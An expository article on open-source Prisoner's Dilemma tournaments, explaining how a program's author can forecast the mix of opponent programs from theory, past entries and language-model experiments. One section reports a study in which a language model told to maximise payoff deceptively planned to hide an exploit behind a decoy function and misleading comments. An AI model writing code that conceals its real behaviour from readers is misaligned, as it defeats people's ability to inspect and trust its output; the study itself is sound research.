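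The library has many contributors. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that it contains more than 250 strategies, some of which researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. When the library's maintainers ran a tournament with every available strategy, the best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th. Here too, a program's rank depended on which other programs took part. Because the library collects strategies that enthusiasts have invented over the years, including deliberately unusual ones, it doesn't show how common each kind would be among programs that people submit.

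The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to find the right answer. To test whether the models relied on helpful names in the code, they also made one version with comments removed and the strategies' names replaced, and another with nearly all names replaced by meaningless strings.

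| Model | Original code | Comments and strategy names removed | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best score was 88%. Replacing the names lowered the stronger models' scores only slightly. The models made more mistakes on the 85 of the 239 strategies that involve chance. Always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time, and Mistral Small scored lower than that when it had to answer at once.

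The accuracy needed for cooperation depends on the mix of opponents, as the earlier condition on reading errors shows. If a program misjudged both conditional cooperators and DefectBots 12% of the time, *a* would be 0.88, *e* would be 0.12, and *a*/*e* would be about 7.3. Conditional cooperators would then earn more than DefectBots once they made up about 16% of the population.

However, the models only had to predict how a strategy would treat CooperateBot. A program in the program game has the harder task of predicting how a strategy would treat a program that is itself examining the strategy's code. A correct "yes" also doesn't distinguish CooperateBot from tit for tat, because both always cooperate with a cooperator.

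### Language models as authors

In 2020, Adrian Hutter experimented with simpler learning agents. Each agent could predict how its opponent would play against it, and had to ignore the opponent with a small probability so that the predictions would end, much as the grounded FairBot does. Hutter reported that the agents cooperated reliably in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they also took account of how their opponents would learn. They often failed to reach a good outcome in the game of chicken. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe this work as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperative equilibria, which conflicts with Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma result.

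In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for repeated games. They gave it one of three objectives:

- **Payoff maximisation:** get the highest score.
- **Cooperative payoff maximisation:** get the highest score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend against exploitation.
- **Deceptive payoff maximisation:** get the highest score, and mislead the opponent where this helps.

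Two agents wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds. In each round, each agent studied its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a new strategy in words, and turned the description into a Python program. The programs then played the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. While playing, each program could read the other's current code and see all the moves so far in the match. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing.

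They also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's color. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own color. The researchers chose this game partly because its strategies are less likely than tit for tat to appear in the model's training data.

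The researchers measured code reading by tracing how each program used its opponent's code. A program scored high if that code affected many of its calculations and decisions. In both games, scores were highest in the first round and then dropped sharply. But the agents still reacted to each other. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classified only 9.9% of the later responses as independent of it.

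The agents mostly stopped writing programs that read code during the match. Instead, they read the opponent's last program themselves and then wrote one that responded to the moves. Their programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they settled on versions of tit for tat, but became more complex in the Coin Game until the last round.

This makes sense in a repeated game, where an opponent's moves soon reveal whether it cooperates. An author who expects to face such programs in repeated matches should prepare mostly for tit for tat. The experiment is much weaker evidence about which programs to expect in the one-shot game, where there are no earlier moves to respond to and language models might still read code.

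The three objectives led to different programs. Agents with the cooperative objective mostly wrote defences and seldom tried to exploit others. Agents with the deceptive objective attempted exploitation most often, and only they made much use of feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. Yet they didn't do much better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents, which lost a modest number of points to the other two kinds.

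In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent's program always followed the same rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next step, choose the best reply, and hide this behind a harmless-looking function and misleading comments. The program it wrote predicted the opponent's step but had no decoy function or comments, so anyone who read the code could see how it worked.

### Which objectives would spread

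Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then asked which of the three objectives would take over a population. They measured each kind of agent's average payoff against each other kind and put these payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, all cooperative agents or all deceptive agents, and the starting mix determined which one the population reached.

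The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is effective and easy to write, whereas the Coin Game also requires planning movements on a grid. The shares in this model are of instructions, not programs. Two agents with the same objective can write quite different code, and the averages don't show those differences. All the agents also used the same language model. A population with a different language model, or with users who give other instructions, could have different payoffs and stable outcomes.

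A smaller experiment tested whether a language model, DeepSeek-V3, could get around CliqueBot's need for identical texts. The researchers asked it to write programs that compare their opponent's code with their own and cooperate if the two are similar. In each of ten runs, two separately written programs played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round in which both cooperated, both did so again in the next round in 305 of 306 cases.

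The instructions probably account for part of this success. They advised the model to start by cooperating and to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive, so the programs could have cooperated without recognising any similarity. The same model also wrote both programs from the same instructions, which makes them much more alike than programs written by strangers would be.

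All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write different programs. Shared authorship would still matter, because if many people ask the same model for a program, each of them will meet programs like their own more often than expected from the overall share of such programs.

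## Predicting the mix from theory

Few contests of this kind have taken place, and an author entering a new one may know only its rules. That author could use theory to forecast the mix of opponents in four ways: from the length of programs, how far ahead people reason, equilibrium, and the author's own choice.

### Weighting programs by length

The first method assumes that short programs are more common than long ones. It borrows from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a prior (a set of starting probabilities) for predicting sequences of data. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* defines this prior by feeding fair coin flips to a universal computer, which can run any program. The flips spell out a particular *n*-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. To forecast the opponent mix, we can give each program the probability that the flips spell out its own text.

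This is easy to try under the rules of the Manifold tournament, where a program sets `r` to 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. The program receives its opponent's text as `c` and its own as `s`, and can run other programs with the function `f`. Suppose someone types at random on a keyboard with 100 characters.

| Program | Text | Characters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | `r=0` | 3 | 10⁻⁶ |
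| CooperateBot | `r=1` | 3 | 10⁻⁶ |
| CliqueBot | `r=c==s` | 6 | 10⁻¹² |
| Grounded FairBot | `r=Math.random()<.05?1:f(c,m,d,s,c)` | 34 | 10⁻⁶⁸ |

Each extra character makes a program 100 times less likely. The two constant programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, have equal weight and together make up all but about one part in two million of the total for these four. Against that mix, DefectBot, CliqueBot and PrudentBot all average 2, FairBot averages 1.5 and CooperateBot averages 1. The three programs tied at 2 differ only in how they score against the rare opponents. CliqueBot, whose text is `r=c==s`, scores very slightly higher than the other two because it is by far the more common of the two rare programs in the table.

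These weights depend heavily on the language. Under the usual rules a program doesn't receive its own text, and the CliqueBot written in Python earlier is about 140 characters longer than a DefectBot in the same style, compared with three characters here. In a language with a one-character command for FairBot, FairBot would be more common than either constant program is here.

The choice of language matters less for some uses of Solomonoff's prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that switching to another universal computer changes the length of the shortest program for a task by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one computer run the other's programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example in Python, where the shortest way to write a very complicated program may be to first write an interpreter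 for a more convenient language.

But a constant difference in length changes a program's probability by a constant factor, which can be enormous. With an alphabet of 100 characters, ten extra characters divide a program's weight by 10²⁰. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice of computer matters for short sequences of data and stops mattering as the data accumulate. An author who hasn't seen any entries has no data, so the choice still matters.

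Leike and Hutter also showed that this can go badly for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using such a prior. For almost any behavior, some universal computer gives a prior under which that behavior looks best to AIXI. Such a prior puts a lot of weight on an environment that never gives reward again once the agent departs from that behavior. The same method works in the program game. For any program X, one can design a language in which the shortest program cooperates only with X's exact text. X then earns at least 2 from most opponents, while every other program earns at most 1 from them, so X is the best choice under the forecast.

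Ruling out contrived languages by insisting on a natural one requires a definition of "natural". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if it means easy to translate into some reference language, someone still has to choose the reference language.

People also don't type at random. In the 2013 tournament, only four of the 21 entries always made the same move.

### Levels of reasoning

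The second method starts from the people who write the programs. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, sort players by how many steps of reasoning they do. Level-0 players choose at random, without thinking about the other players. Players at each higher level assume that everyone else does fewer steps of reasoning than they do. They know the relative sizes of the levels below them and choose the best reply to that mix. In the older level-*k* models, players above level 0 reply only to the level directly below their own.

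Their main example is a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level 0 players average 50, so level 1 players pick 33. Level 2 players expect a mixture of the two and pick about 27. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but in experiments the average is typically between 20 and 35.

The model needs one number, the mean number of steps τ. The share of players at level *n* is then

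e^(−τ) τⁿ / *n*!

With τ = 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3, which leaves about 7% for all higher levels. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately in 60 games and found a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. Trained players reason further. The estimate for game theorists in the number contest was 3.7.

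To apply this to the program game, we have to decide what level 0 submits. Suppose level 0 ignores the opponent's code and flips a coin between CooperateBot and DefectBot. Level 1 then does best by defecting, which earns 2 on average, because constant programs can't respond to cooperation. If level 1 submits DefectBot, level 2 also faces only constant programs, so defecting is again a best reply, as it is for every later level. Camerer and colleagues proved more generally that once one level plays an equilibrium strategy without randomising, all higher levels play it too. The forecast is therefore 89% DefectBots and 11% CooperateBots.

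CliqueBot and PrudentBot are also best replies for level 1, because they defect against both constant programs and so earn the same as DefectBot. The whole forecast depends on how level 1 breaks this tie, as the table shows for τ = 1.5. The last column gives the chance that two randomly paired entrants both cooperate.

| What authors do when programs tie | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | PrudentBot | Both cooperate |
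|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick DefectBot | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Split equally; all CliqueBots share a text | 11% | 22% | 33% | 33% | 23% |
| Split equally; all CliqueBots differ | 11% | 22% | 11% | 55% | 32% |
| Always pick PrudentBot | 11% | 11% | 0% | 78% | 62% |

In the second row, level 1 splits evenly among DefectBot, CliqueBot and PrudentBot. Level 2 therefore expects 20% CooperateBots, 40% DefectBots, 20% CliqueBots and 20% PrudentBots. CliqueBot and PrudentBot each earn 1.6 against this mix because they can cooperate with their own kind, while DefectBot earns 1.4. Unconditional defection is thus no longer a best reply for level 2 once some level-1 authors submit conditional programs. If the CliqueBots all have different texts, they earn only 1.4, and everyone at level 2 and above submits PrudentBot.

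Camerer and colleagues assume that players split ties equally, but small considerations would break this tie. If programs are penalised at all for analysing code, PrudentBot is no longer tied for best. If a level-1 author sees any chance of meeting somebody who reasons the same way, DefectBot also loses its place in the tie, because the other two programs can cooperate with their own copies. The model assumes that level-1 authors see no such chance. When Camerer and colleagues let players take account of others at their own level, the model fitted five sets of data less well.

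Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, examined people's beliefs directly by having one group play games and another predict its choices. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who chose the best reply to them. This supports the general idea of mixed levels, but it doesn't show how program authors would break a tie between programs.

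The assumption about level 0 matters as much as the ties. Camerer and colleagues normally let level 0 choose every available strategy with equal probability. If the available strategies are CooperateBot, DefectBot, CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, then PrudentBot earns 1.8 against level 0 and no other program earns more than 1.6. Level 1 therefore submits PrudentBot, and so does every higher level, since two PrudentBots are an equilibrium. Changing only the assumption about level 0 changes the forecast from 89% DefectBots to 82% PrudentBots.

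"Equal probability" is also hard to define over infinitely many programs. Weighting level 0's programs by length would solve this, but the prediction would again depend on the programming language. An author's level is also hard to infer from a program. For example, at least two of the people who entered CooperateBots in 2013 had thought about their opponents and expected them to cooperate.

### Equilibrium as a forecast

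A third way is to predict that the mix will be an equilibrium, because otherwise some authors could do better with another program. The forecaster needs the payoffs and a list of available programs, and can then either search for mixes in which nobody gains by switching or simulate the spread of successful programs and use the final mix as the forecast.

Rationality alone won't bring authors to an equilibrium. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* notes that in many games behavior is completely unrestricted even if everyone is rational, knows that everyone else is, and so on. The program game is one of them. For any program A that always returns a move, an author can imagine an opponent that cooperates only with A's exact text. A is a best reply to that opponent, because A earns at least 2 against it and every other program earns at most 1. The opponent is in turn a best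 reply to a program that cooperates only with the opponent's text, and the chain can go on forever. A rational author with suitable beliefs about other rational authors could therefore submit any program that always returns a move.

Equilibrium also requires those beliefs to be correct, but Tennenholtz's theorem still allows a wide range of outcomes. Even if we can predict mutual cooperation, we can't tell from that which programs the players will use, because several designs can sustain it.

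A selection process narrows down the level of cooperation more than it narrows down the mix of programs. In the main simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, every population ended up cooperating fully, but the final shares of the programs varied widely. A program's author would most like to know those shares.

Equilibrium forecasts also predict weak entries poorly. Duclaux and colleagues decided against a much larger set of programs because adding strictly dominated ones, which always earn less than some alternative, leaves the equilibria unchanged. That reasoning is sound for finding equilibria, but people do enter weak programs, and a program's author needs to know how many to expect before deciding whether to write code that exploits them.

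A forecast can also change the mix if authors hear about it. Suppose an organiser correctly predicts the mix of five programs used earlier, in which 20% are PrudentBots, and publishes the prediction before the deadline. PrudentBot is the best reply to that mix. If half of the authors in each other group switch to it, PrudentBots make up 60% of the field and the prediction is badly wrong. PrudentBot is still the best of the five against the new mix, so the advice to submit it remains correct.

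Advice to submit the program that scores best against the predicted mix can also fail, because authors who follow it change the mix. Suppose 60% of authors plan to submit FairBots and 40% DefectBots, and a program loses 0.5 points for reading its opponent's code. Against this mix, CooperateBot scores 1.2, FairBot 1.1 after the deduction, and DefectBot 1. If a quarter of each group learns that CooperateBot scores best and switches to it, the field becomes 45% FairBots, 30% DefectBots and 25% CooperateBots. DefectBot now scores 1.5 and CooperateBot 1.4, so those who switched would have done better with DefectBot.

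A predicted mix can stay correct after everyone hears the prediction only if it is an equilibrium. Announcing an equilibrium can also bring it about. For example, if a trusted organiser publishes the text of a CliqueBot and says that everyone will submit it, each author who believes this should submit it.

The Manifold tournament, whose entries were public, comes closest to a real example. One entrant wrote a program that always cooperated with entry number 2, the organiser's tit for tat, and always defected against the other 13 of the first 14 entries. It cooperated with later entries until they defected. An author who waits can tailor a program to more of the field. The organiser switched to separate rounds for the sequel, partly so that nobody would gain by submitting at the last moment.

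### One's own choice as evidence

In the last method, a program's author uses their own decision as evidence of what other people will decide. This builds on Rapoport and Hofstadter's argument that players who reason identically should cooperate, which Hofstadter called superrationality.

Ilan Fischer of the University of Haifa developed a version that doesn't require the players to be identical. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent makes the same move as the player, whichever move that is. The expected payoffs are

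Cooperate: R*p* + S(1 − *p*)

Defect: P*p* + T(1 − *p*)

Cooperating is better when *p* exceeds the similarity threshold

(T − S)/(T − S + R − P)

With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4. The theory also predicts how people behave, which Fischer tested on 215 students. Among students led to feel similar to their opponent, 59% cooperated in a game with a threshold of 0.63 and 34% in a game with a threshold of 0.8. Among those led to feel dissimilar, 33% cooperated in the first game and 25% in the second.

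In the program game, an author's choice is evidence about programs instead of single moves. Suppose that with probability *s* the opponent's author reasons in the same way and submits the same program, and that otherwise the opponent comes from the earlier mix of five programs. The expected payoff of program A is then

*s* *u*(A, A) + (1 − *s*) E(A)

where *u*(A, A) is what A earns against its own copy and E(A) is its average against the mix. CooperateBot expects 2*s* + 1.0(1 − *s*) and DefectBot expects *s* + 1.4(1 − *s*), so CooperateBot is better once *s* exceeds about 0.29. PrudentBot, which expects 2*s* + 1.9(1 − *s*), does at least as well as the other four whatever *s* is.

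When authors reason similarly, a conditional cooperator that tests behavior benefits even if their programs are written differently, whereas CliqueBot benefits only if they also write identical code.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such similarities arise. Agents may share an origin, as when several AI systems use the same base model, or they may independently find similar solutions to the same task. The paper also proves that a prior like Solomonoff's leads an agent to expect some similarity. This prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions of whole worlds, and a world with similar agents has a shorter description because part of it can describe more than one agent.

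The keyboard example roughly illustrates this. A FairBot facing a DefectBot takes 34 + 3 = 37 characters to describe. Two FairBots would take 68 if each were typed in full, but only 36 if a two-character instruction meant "the same again". That is one character shorter than 37, so an author who submits FairBot should then consider a copy 100 times as likely as a DefectBot. If the instruction took four characters, the DefectBot would be 100 times as likely as the copy. The prior therefore gives a reason to expect similar opponents, but how many to expect again depends on the language.

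The standard objection is that one author's choice doesn't cause another's. The opponent's author will submit the same program whatever the first author does, and against a program that ignores code, DefectBot always earns 1 more than CooperateBot. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, therefore recommends defecting even against an identical copy if neither can see the other's choice. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. This favors cooperating with an identical copy, because an agent that learns it has cooperated also learns that its copy has.

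Hofstadter replied that the argument doesn't depend on any causal influence. Two people who are good at mathematics will get the same answer to the same problem without affecting each other. If two authors reason alike, one can't cooperate while the other defects. An author who is about to cooperate and then sees a chance to gain by defecting should expect the other to see it too.

This reply depends on how similar the authors are, which is hard for them to judge. An author who believes that *p* is 0.8 will cooperate, but if only 60% of opponents make the same move, cooperating earns 1.2 on average and defecting would have earned 1.8. People who have studied superrationality may also overestimate how many of their opponents have studied it too.

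The ability to read code makes the dispute less important. PrudentBot earns at least as much as DefectBot against each of the five programs, so even an author who accepts the causal objection has no reason to prefer DefectBot against them, unless analysing code takes substantial resources. Similar reasoning can still help an author who has chosen CliqueBot pick its exact text. The shortest or most widely published version is a sensible choice, because another author with the same problem is likely to consider it first.

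## Estimating the mix from samples of programs or moves

The theoretical methods give conflicting forecasts, so an author should look at actual programs where possible. An earlier contest may have published its entries, and in a contest with several rounds, authors may be able to read the previous round's programs. They can then sort the programs into kinds and count how many there are of each.

### Sorting programs with test opponents

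One way to sort programs is to run each against the same few opponents. The table shows how the five programs from the payoff calculations respond to three test opponents and to copies of themselves.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |
| CliqueBot | D | D | D | C |
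| FairBot | C | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | C | C |

All five rows are different, so these four matches are enough to tell the five programs apart. CliqueBot would look the same as DefectBot without the match against its own copy, and the same as PrudentBot without the match against FairBot.

Other programs can have the same row as one of these five. The sample entry from 2013, which cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, has the same row as FairBot, but it defects against PrudentBot, while FairBot cooperates. An author who ran only these four matches would therefore overlook the programs that defect against those that exploit CooperateBots.

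Adding PrudentBot as a test opponent solves this problem, but no finite list of opponents can separate every pair of programs. For example, DupocTrollBot behaves exactly like CooperateBot except against DupocBot.

A program may also recognise a test opponent and cooperate just to pass the test, as Quinn's 2013 entry tried to do. Writing each test opponent in several different ways makes this harder.

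Detecting random programs requires repeated matches, because a program that flips a fair coin has a 1 in 16 chance of producing any given row of the table in a single run. If the author runs each match five times, the chance that the coin-flipper makes the same move every time against each of the four opponents is only about 1 in 65,000. Programs that rarely act at random are harder to detect. A grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 will defect in all five matches against DefectBot about 77% of the time, so it will usually look like a FairBot that tests by proof.

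Axelrod used a similar set of test opponents to analyse his second tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He found that strategies' scores against five "representative" strategies explained 97.9% of the variation in their average scores. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reran the tournament and found that scores against the same five explained 95.7%. However, the five came from the same group of entrants whose scores they predicted, and none of the strategies could read an opponent's code.

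The most useful test opponent is the program the author plans to submit. Its average payoff against the sampled programs is a direct estimate of its expected payoff, even if the author can't tell what kinds of program are in the sample.

### From counts to shares

The 2013 field had three CooperateBots among its 21 entries, or 14%. To estimate their share in the wider population of possible entrants, an author can combine this count with a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for a list of shares that add up to 1. The prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. If it includes *aᵢ* imaginary programs of kind *i*, and the author then finds *nᵢ* of them in a sample of *n*, the mean estimate of that kind's share is

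(*nᵢ* + *aᵢ*)/(*n* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

Suppose the author distinguishes only CooperateBots from everything else and adds one imagined program of each kind to the count. This is equivalent to assuming that every possible share of CooperateBots was equally likely before the count. The estimated share is then (3 + 1)/(21 + 2) = 4/23, or about 0.17, and the true share has a 95% probability of being between about 0.05 and 0.35.

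The prior doesn't matter much here. If the author instead uses the five categories from the earlier table of 2013 entries, with one imaginary program in each, the estimate is 4/26, or about 0.15. Sample size matters more. With 30 CooperateBots among 210 entries, the interval would narrow to about 0.10 to 0.20.

All of this assumes that the sampled programs are independent draws from the same population as the future opponents.

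### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

The Dirichlet formula requires a list of possible kinds, but new contests attract new designs. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a rule for estimating the share of a population that belongs to kinds missing from a sample, and Good published it in 1953. If *n*₁ kinds appear exactly once in a sample of *n* programs, the estimated share is *n*₁/*n*.

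We can see why by setting aside each program in turn and checking whether the rest of the sample contains another of its kind. It doesn't for the *n*₁ programs that are the only ones of their kind. These make up a fraction *n*₁/*n* of the sample, and each would have been new to somebody who had seen all the other programs. The chance that the next program is of a new kind is therefore about *n*₁/*n*.

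If we count the three CooperateBots of 2013 as one kind, the four random programs as another, and each of the other 14 entries as its own kind, the rule estimates that 14/21, or 67%, of the population belongs to unseen kinds. If we instead group 12 of those 14, the more complicated designs, as one kind, only two entries are unique and the estimate falls to 2/21, or about 10%. The broader grouping makes the sample look more complete, but it helps an author only if the programs within a group would treat the author's program alike.

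### How many programs settle the choice

An author deciding between PrudentBot and CliqueBot needs to know only whether *f* + *p* exceeds *k*, because PrudentBot earns more whenever it does. The author can therefore choose without an accurate estimate of every share, and can ignore any CooperateBots and DefectBots in the sample.

Suppose the sample contains *a* FairBots and PrudentBots in total, and *b* CliqueBots with the same text as the one the author would submit. The author uses a Dirichlet prior with one imaginary program in each of three groups: FairBots and PrudentBots, these CliqueBots, and everything else. The probability that *f* + *p* exceeds *k* then equals the probability of getting at most *a* heads in *a* + *b* + 1 tosses of a fair coin.

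This probability is 31/32, or about 97%, for a sample of four FairBots or PrudentBots and no CliqueBots. Adding one CliqueBot to the sample lowers it to 89%. A sample of ten FairBots or PrudentBots and five CliqueBots also gives 89%, even though the ratio is 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

We can also work out how large a sample an author is likely to need. Let δ be the gap *f* + *p* − *k*, and let *s* be the total *f* + *p* + *k*. Count each FairBot or PrudentBot as +1, each CliqueBot as −1 and everything else as 0. The average count per program is δ and its variance is *s* − δ². For the sample to point to the better program about 95% of the time, it needs roughly

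2.7(*s* − δ²)/δ²

programs, as the table shows for three mixes.

| FairBots and PrudentBots | CliqueBots | Programs needed | Cost of the wrong choice per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8 | 0.40 |
| 35% | 25% | 160 | 0.10 |
| 31% | 29% | 4,100 | 0.02 |

Detecting small gaps takes very large samples, but an author loses little by misjudging them. If the two groups together make up 60% of opponents, a sample the size of the 2013 field is large enough to detect gaps of about 0.26 or more.

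### When only moves are visible

If authors keep their code secret, other people may still be able to watch their programs play. Economists have a similar problem when they study people, whose strategies they can't observe directly. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the strategy frequency estimation method in 2011 to handle this problem.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, explain how it works. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, but makes the opposite move by mistake with probability γ. If player *i*'s moves agree with strategy *j* in *m* cases and disagree in *w* cases, the probability of those moves under that strategy is

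*Lᵢⱼ* = (1 − γ)ᵐ γʷ

The method then looks for the shares *x*₁, *x*₂, … and the error rate γ that make all the observed moves most likely. That means maximising the sum, over all players, of

ln(*x*₁*Lᵢ*₁ + *x*₂*Lᵢ*₂ + …)

Suppose a program cooperates with CooperateBot and FairBot but defects against DefectBot, and γ is 0.05. These moves have probability 0.857 if the program is a FairBot, 0.045 if it is a CooperateBot or a PrudentBot, and 0.002 if it is a DefectBot or a CliqueBot with a different text. If all five kinds were equally common, the probability that the program is a FairBot would be about 90%. Averaging these probabilities over all the observed programs gives new estimates of the shares. The researcher can repeat this with the new shares, updating γ each time, until the estimates stop changing much.

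Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether statistical methods can recover people's strategies from their moves. They had people reveal their strategies, most of which were always defecting, tit for tat or grim trigger. Estimates based on the moves alone recovered these strategies fairly well.

But no statistical method can distinguish between programs that make the same moves in every observed match. DefectBot and CliqueBot both defect against all outsiders, so matches against outsiders reveal only the total *d* + *k*. Suppose this total is 40%, and FairBots and PrudentBots make up 20%. PrudentBot is the better choice if the 40% are all DefectBots, but CliqueBot is better if they are all CliqueBots with the same text.

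Matches between members of the population provide more information, because two identical CliqueBots cooperate with each other. But if CliqueBots make up 10% of the population, they meet each other in only 1% of random pairings. Even an author who discovered the clique this way couldn't join it without its exact text.

Programs that differ only in how they respond to defection are hard to tell apart when almost everyone cooperates. Anwar and Georgalos studied repeated games in which 234 people played either the language model GPT-5.2 or each other, with payoffs T=37, R=30, P=17 and S=0. When people could chat with the model, fewer than one round in six came after a defection. In the other rounds, always cooperating, tit for tat and grim trigger all produce the same move.

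This made the estimates for GPT-5.2 unstable. Its estimated share of tit for tat was 90% without chat. When people chatted with it before each series of rounds, the estimate was 47% tit for tat and 43% grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the difference to the moves the model faced, not to a change in its strategy.

The estimated mix can also depend on which strategies are considered. Using data from the same treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55% of people played tit for tat. Breitmoser considered strategies that choose moves at random, and estimated that 90% played one of these, Semi-Grim.

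### Building a payoff table by simulation

An author who has the code of many programs may not know how they would do against each other. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method for games that are too complicated to analyse on paper. Applied to the program game, it works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of programs. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) suggests starting with the most salient candidates.
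2. Run every program against every other and against its own copy, and put the average payoffs in a table. Eight programs have 36 pairings, and 21 programs have 231.
3. Solve the table by finding an equilibrium or by running the replicator equation.
4. Look for a new program that would earn more against this solution than the programs already in it. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

Suppose the first table contains CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, and the replicator equation leads to a mix of 77% FairBots and 23% CooperateBots, as in an earlier example. Every program in that mix earns 2. PrudentBot would earn 0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 3 = 2.23, so the author adds it to the table. PrudentBots then spread and drive out the CooperateBots.

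Some choices of starting programs make the process stop too early. If the first table contains only CooperateBot and DefectBot, the solution is for everyone to submit DefectBot. No new program can earn more than 1 against DefectBots, so step 4 adds nothing. But a small group of FairBots would earn more than the DefectBots by cooperating with each other. In the program game, an author should therefore also test how several copies of a new program would do together.

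Researchers have used this method to study contests between independently written programs, such as the Trading Agent Competition, in which teams wrote software to trade in simulated markets. Wellman and colleagues report that this kind of analysis helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain contest was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting.

The payoff table covers only some of the possible programs, and its averages contain sampling error. With the payoffs used here, the average over 100 matches between two programs that move at random has a standard error of at most 0.15 points.

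The table also shows only what each program earns, not how many people will submit it. An author who has a sample of real entries can skip step 3 and weight the payoffs by each program's estimated share of the entries. This weighting keeps weak programs in the forecast even though no equilibrium would include them.

### Samples written by language models

If no earlier entries are available, an author could give a language model the rules and ask it to write some. This is an easy way to get hundreds of programs, but the sample will reflect the kinds of programs the model tends to write.

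Anwar and Georgalos's experiment shows that those habits can differ greatly from people's. In games without chat, they estimated that 40% of people always defected, compared with none of the GPT-5.2 players. The model cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten series. They also cite research that found language models cooperate more than people and use less varied strategies. These results concern moves in repeated games, and newer models may behave differently. But if the programs show the same tendencies, a sample written by one model will contain too few DefectBots and too few unusual designs.

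Language models may also respond less to incentives than people do. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a much older model, cooperated at high rates largely regardless of the reward for cooperation or the chance of another round. If newer models respond as little to incentives when they write programs, changing the payoffs would barely change a sample of model-written programs, although it might change people's entries.

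Programs written from the same prompt also resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent programs. Suppose an author generates ten programs from each of ten prompts, and the correlation between programs from the same prompt is 0.5. For estimating a share, the 100 programs give about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent ones.

An author can check for bias by asking the model to enter a past contest and comparing its programs with the ones people submitted. The results of the 2013 tournament are public, so a model may have learned them in training. An unpublished contest would be a better test. The sample is most useful for estimating what people will submit if they ask the same model for a program and don't edit it.

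### Samples from the wrong population

A sample of programs that people wrote can also be unrepresentative, as it was in Axelrod's second tournament. Its 63 strategies played repeated games with payoffs T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, and they saw only past moves, not code. Tit for tat won, as it had in the first tournament, and the result strongly influenced later research on cooperation.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reports 25,000 reruns using the surviving code. Tit for tat won 63% of them, and a strategy by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The average rate of cooperation was 75%. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many had designed strategies that resembled it or cooperated well with it, so tit for tat was likely to succeed in the resulting population.

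The researchers then added strategies from the Axelrod library. When they tried every possible set of four newcomers, tit for tat still won about 75% of the tournaments. Four newcomers in a field of 67 can't change the mix much, so this is only weak evidence that the original result was robust.

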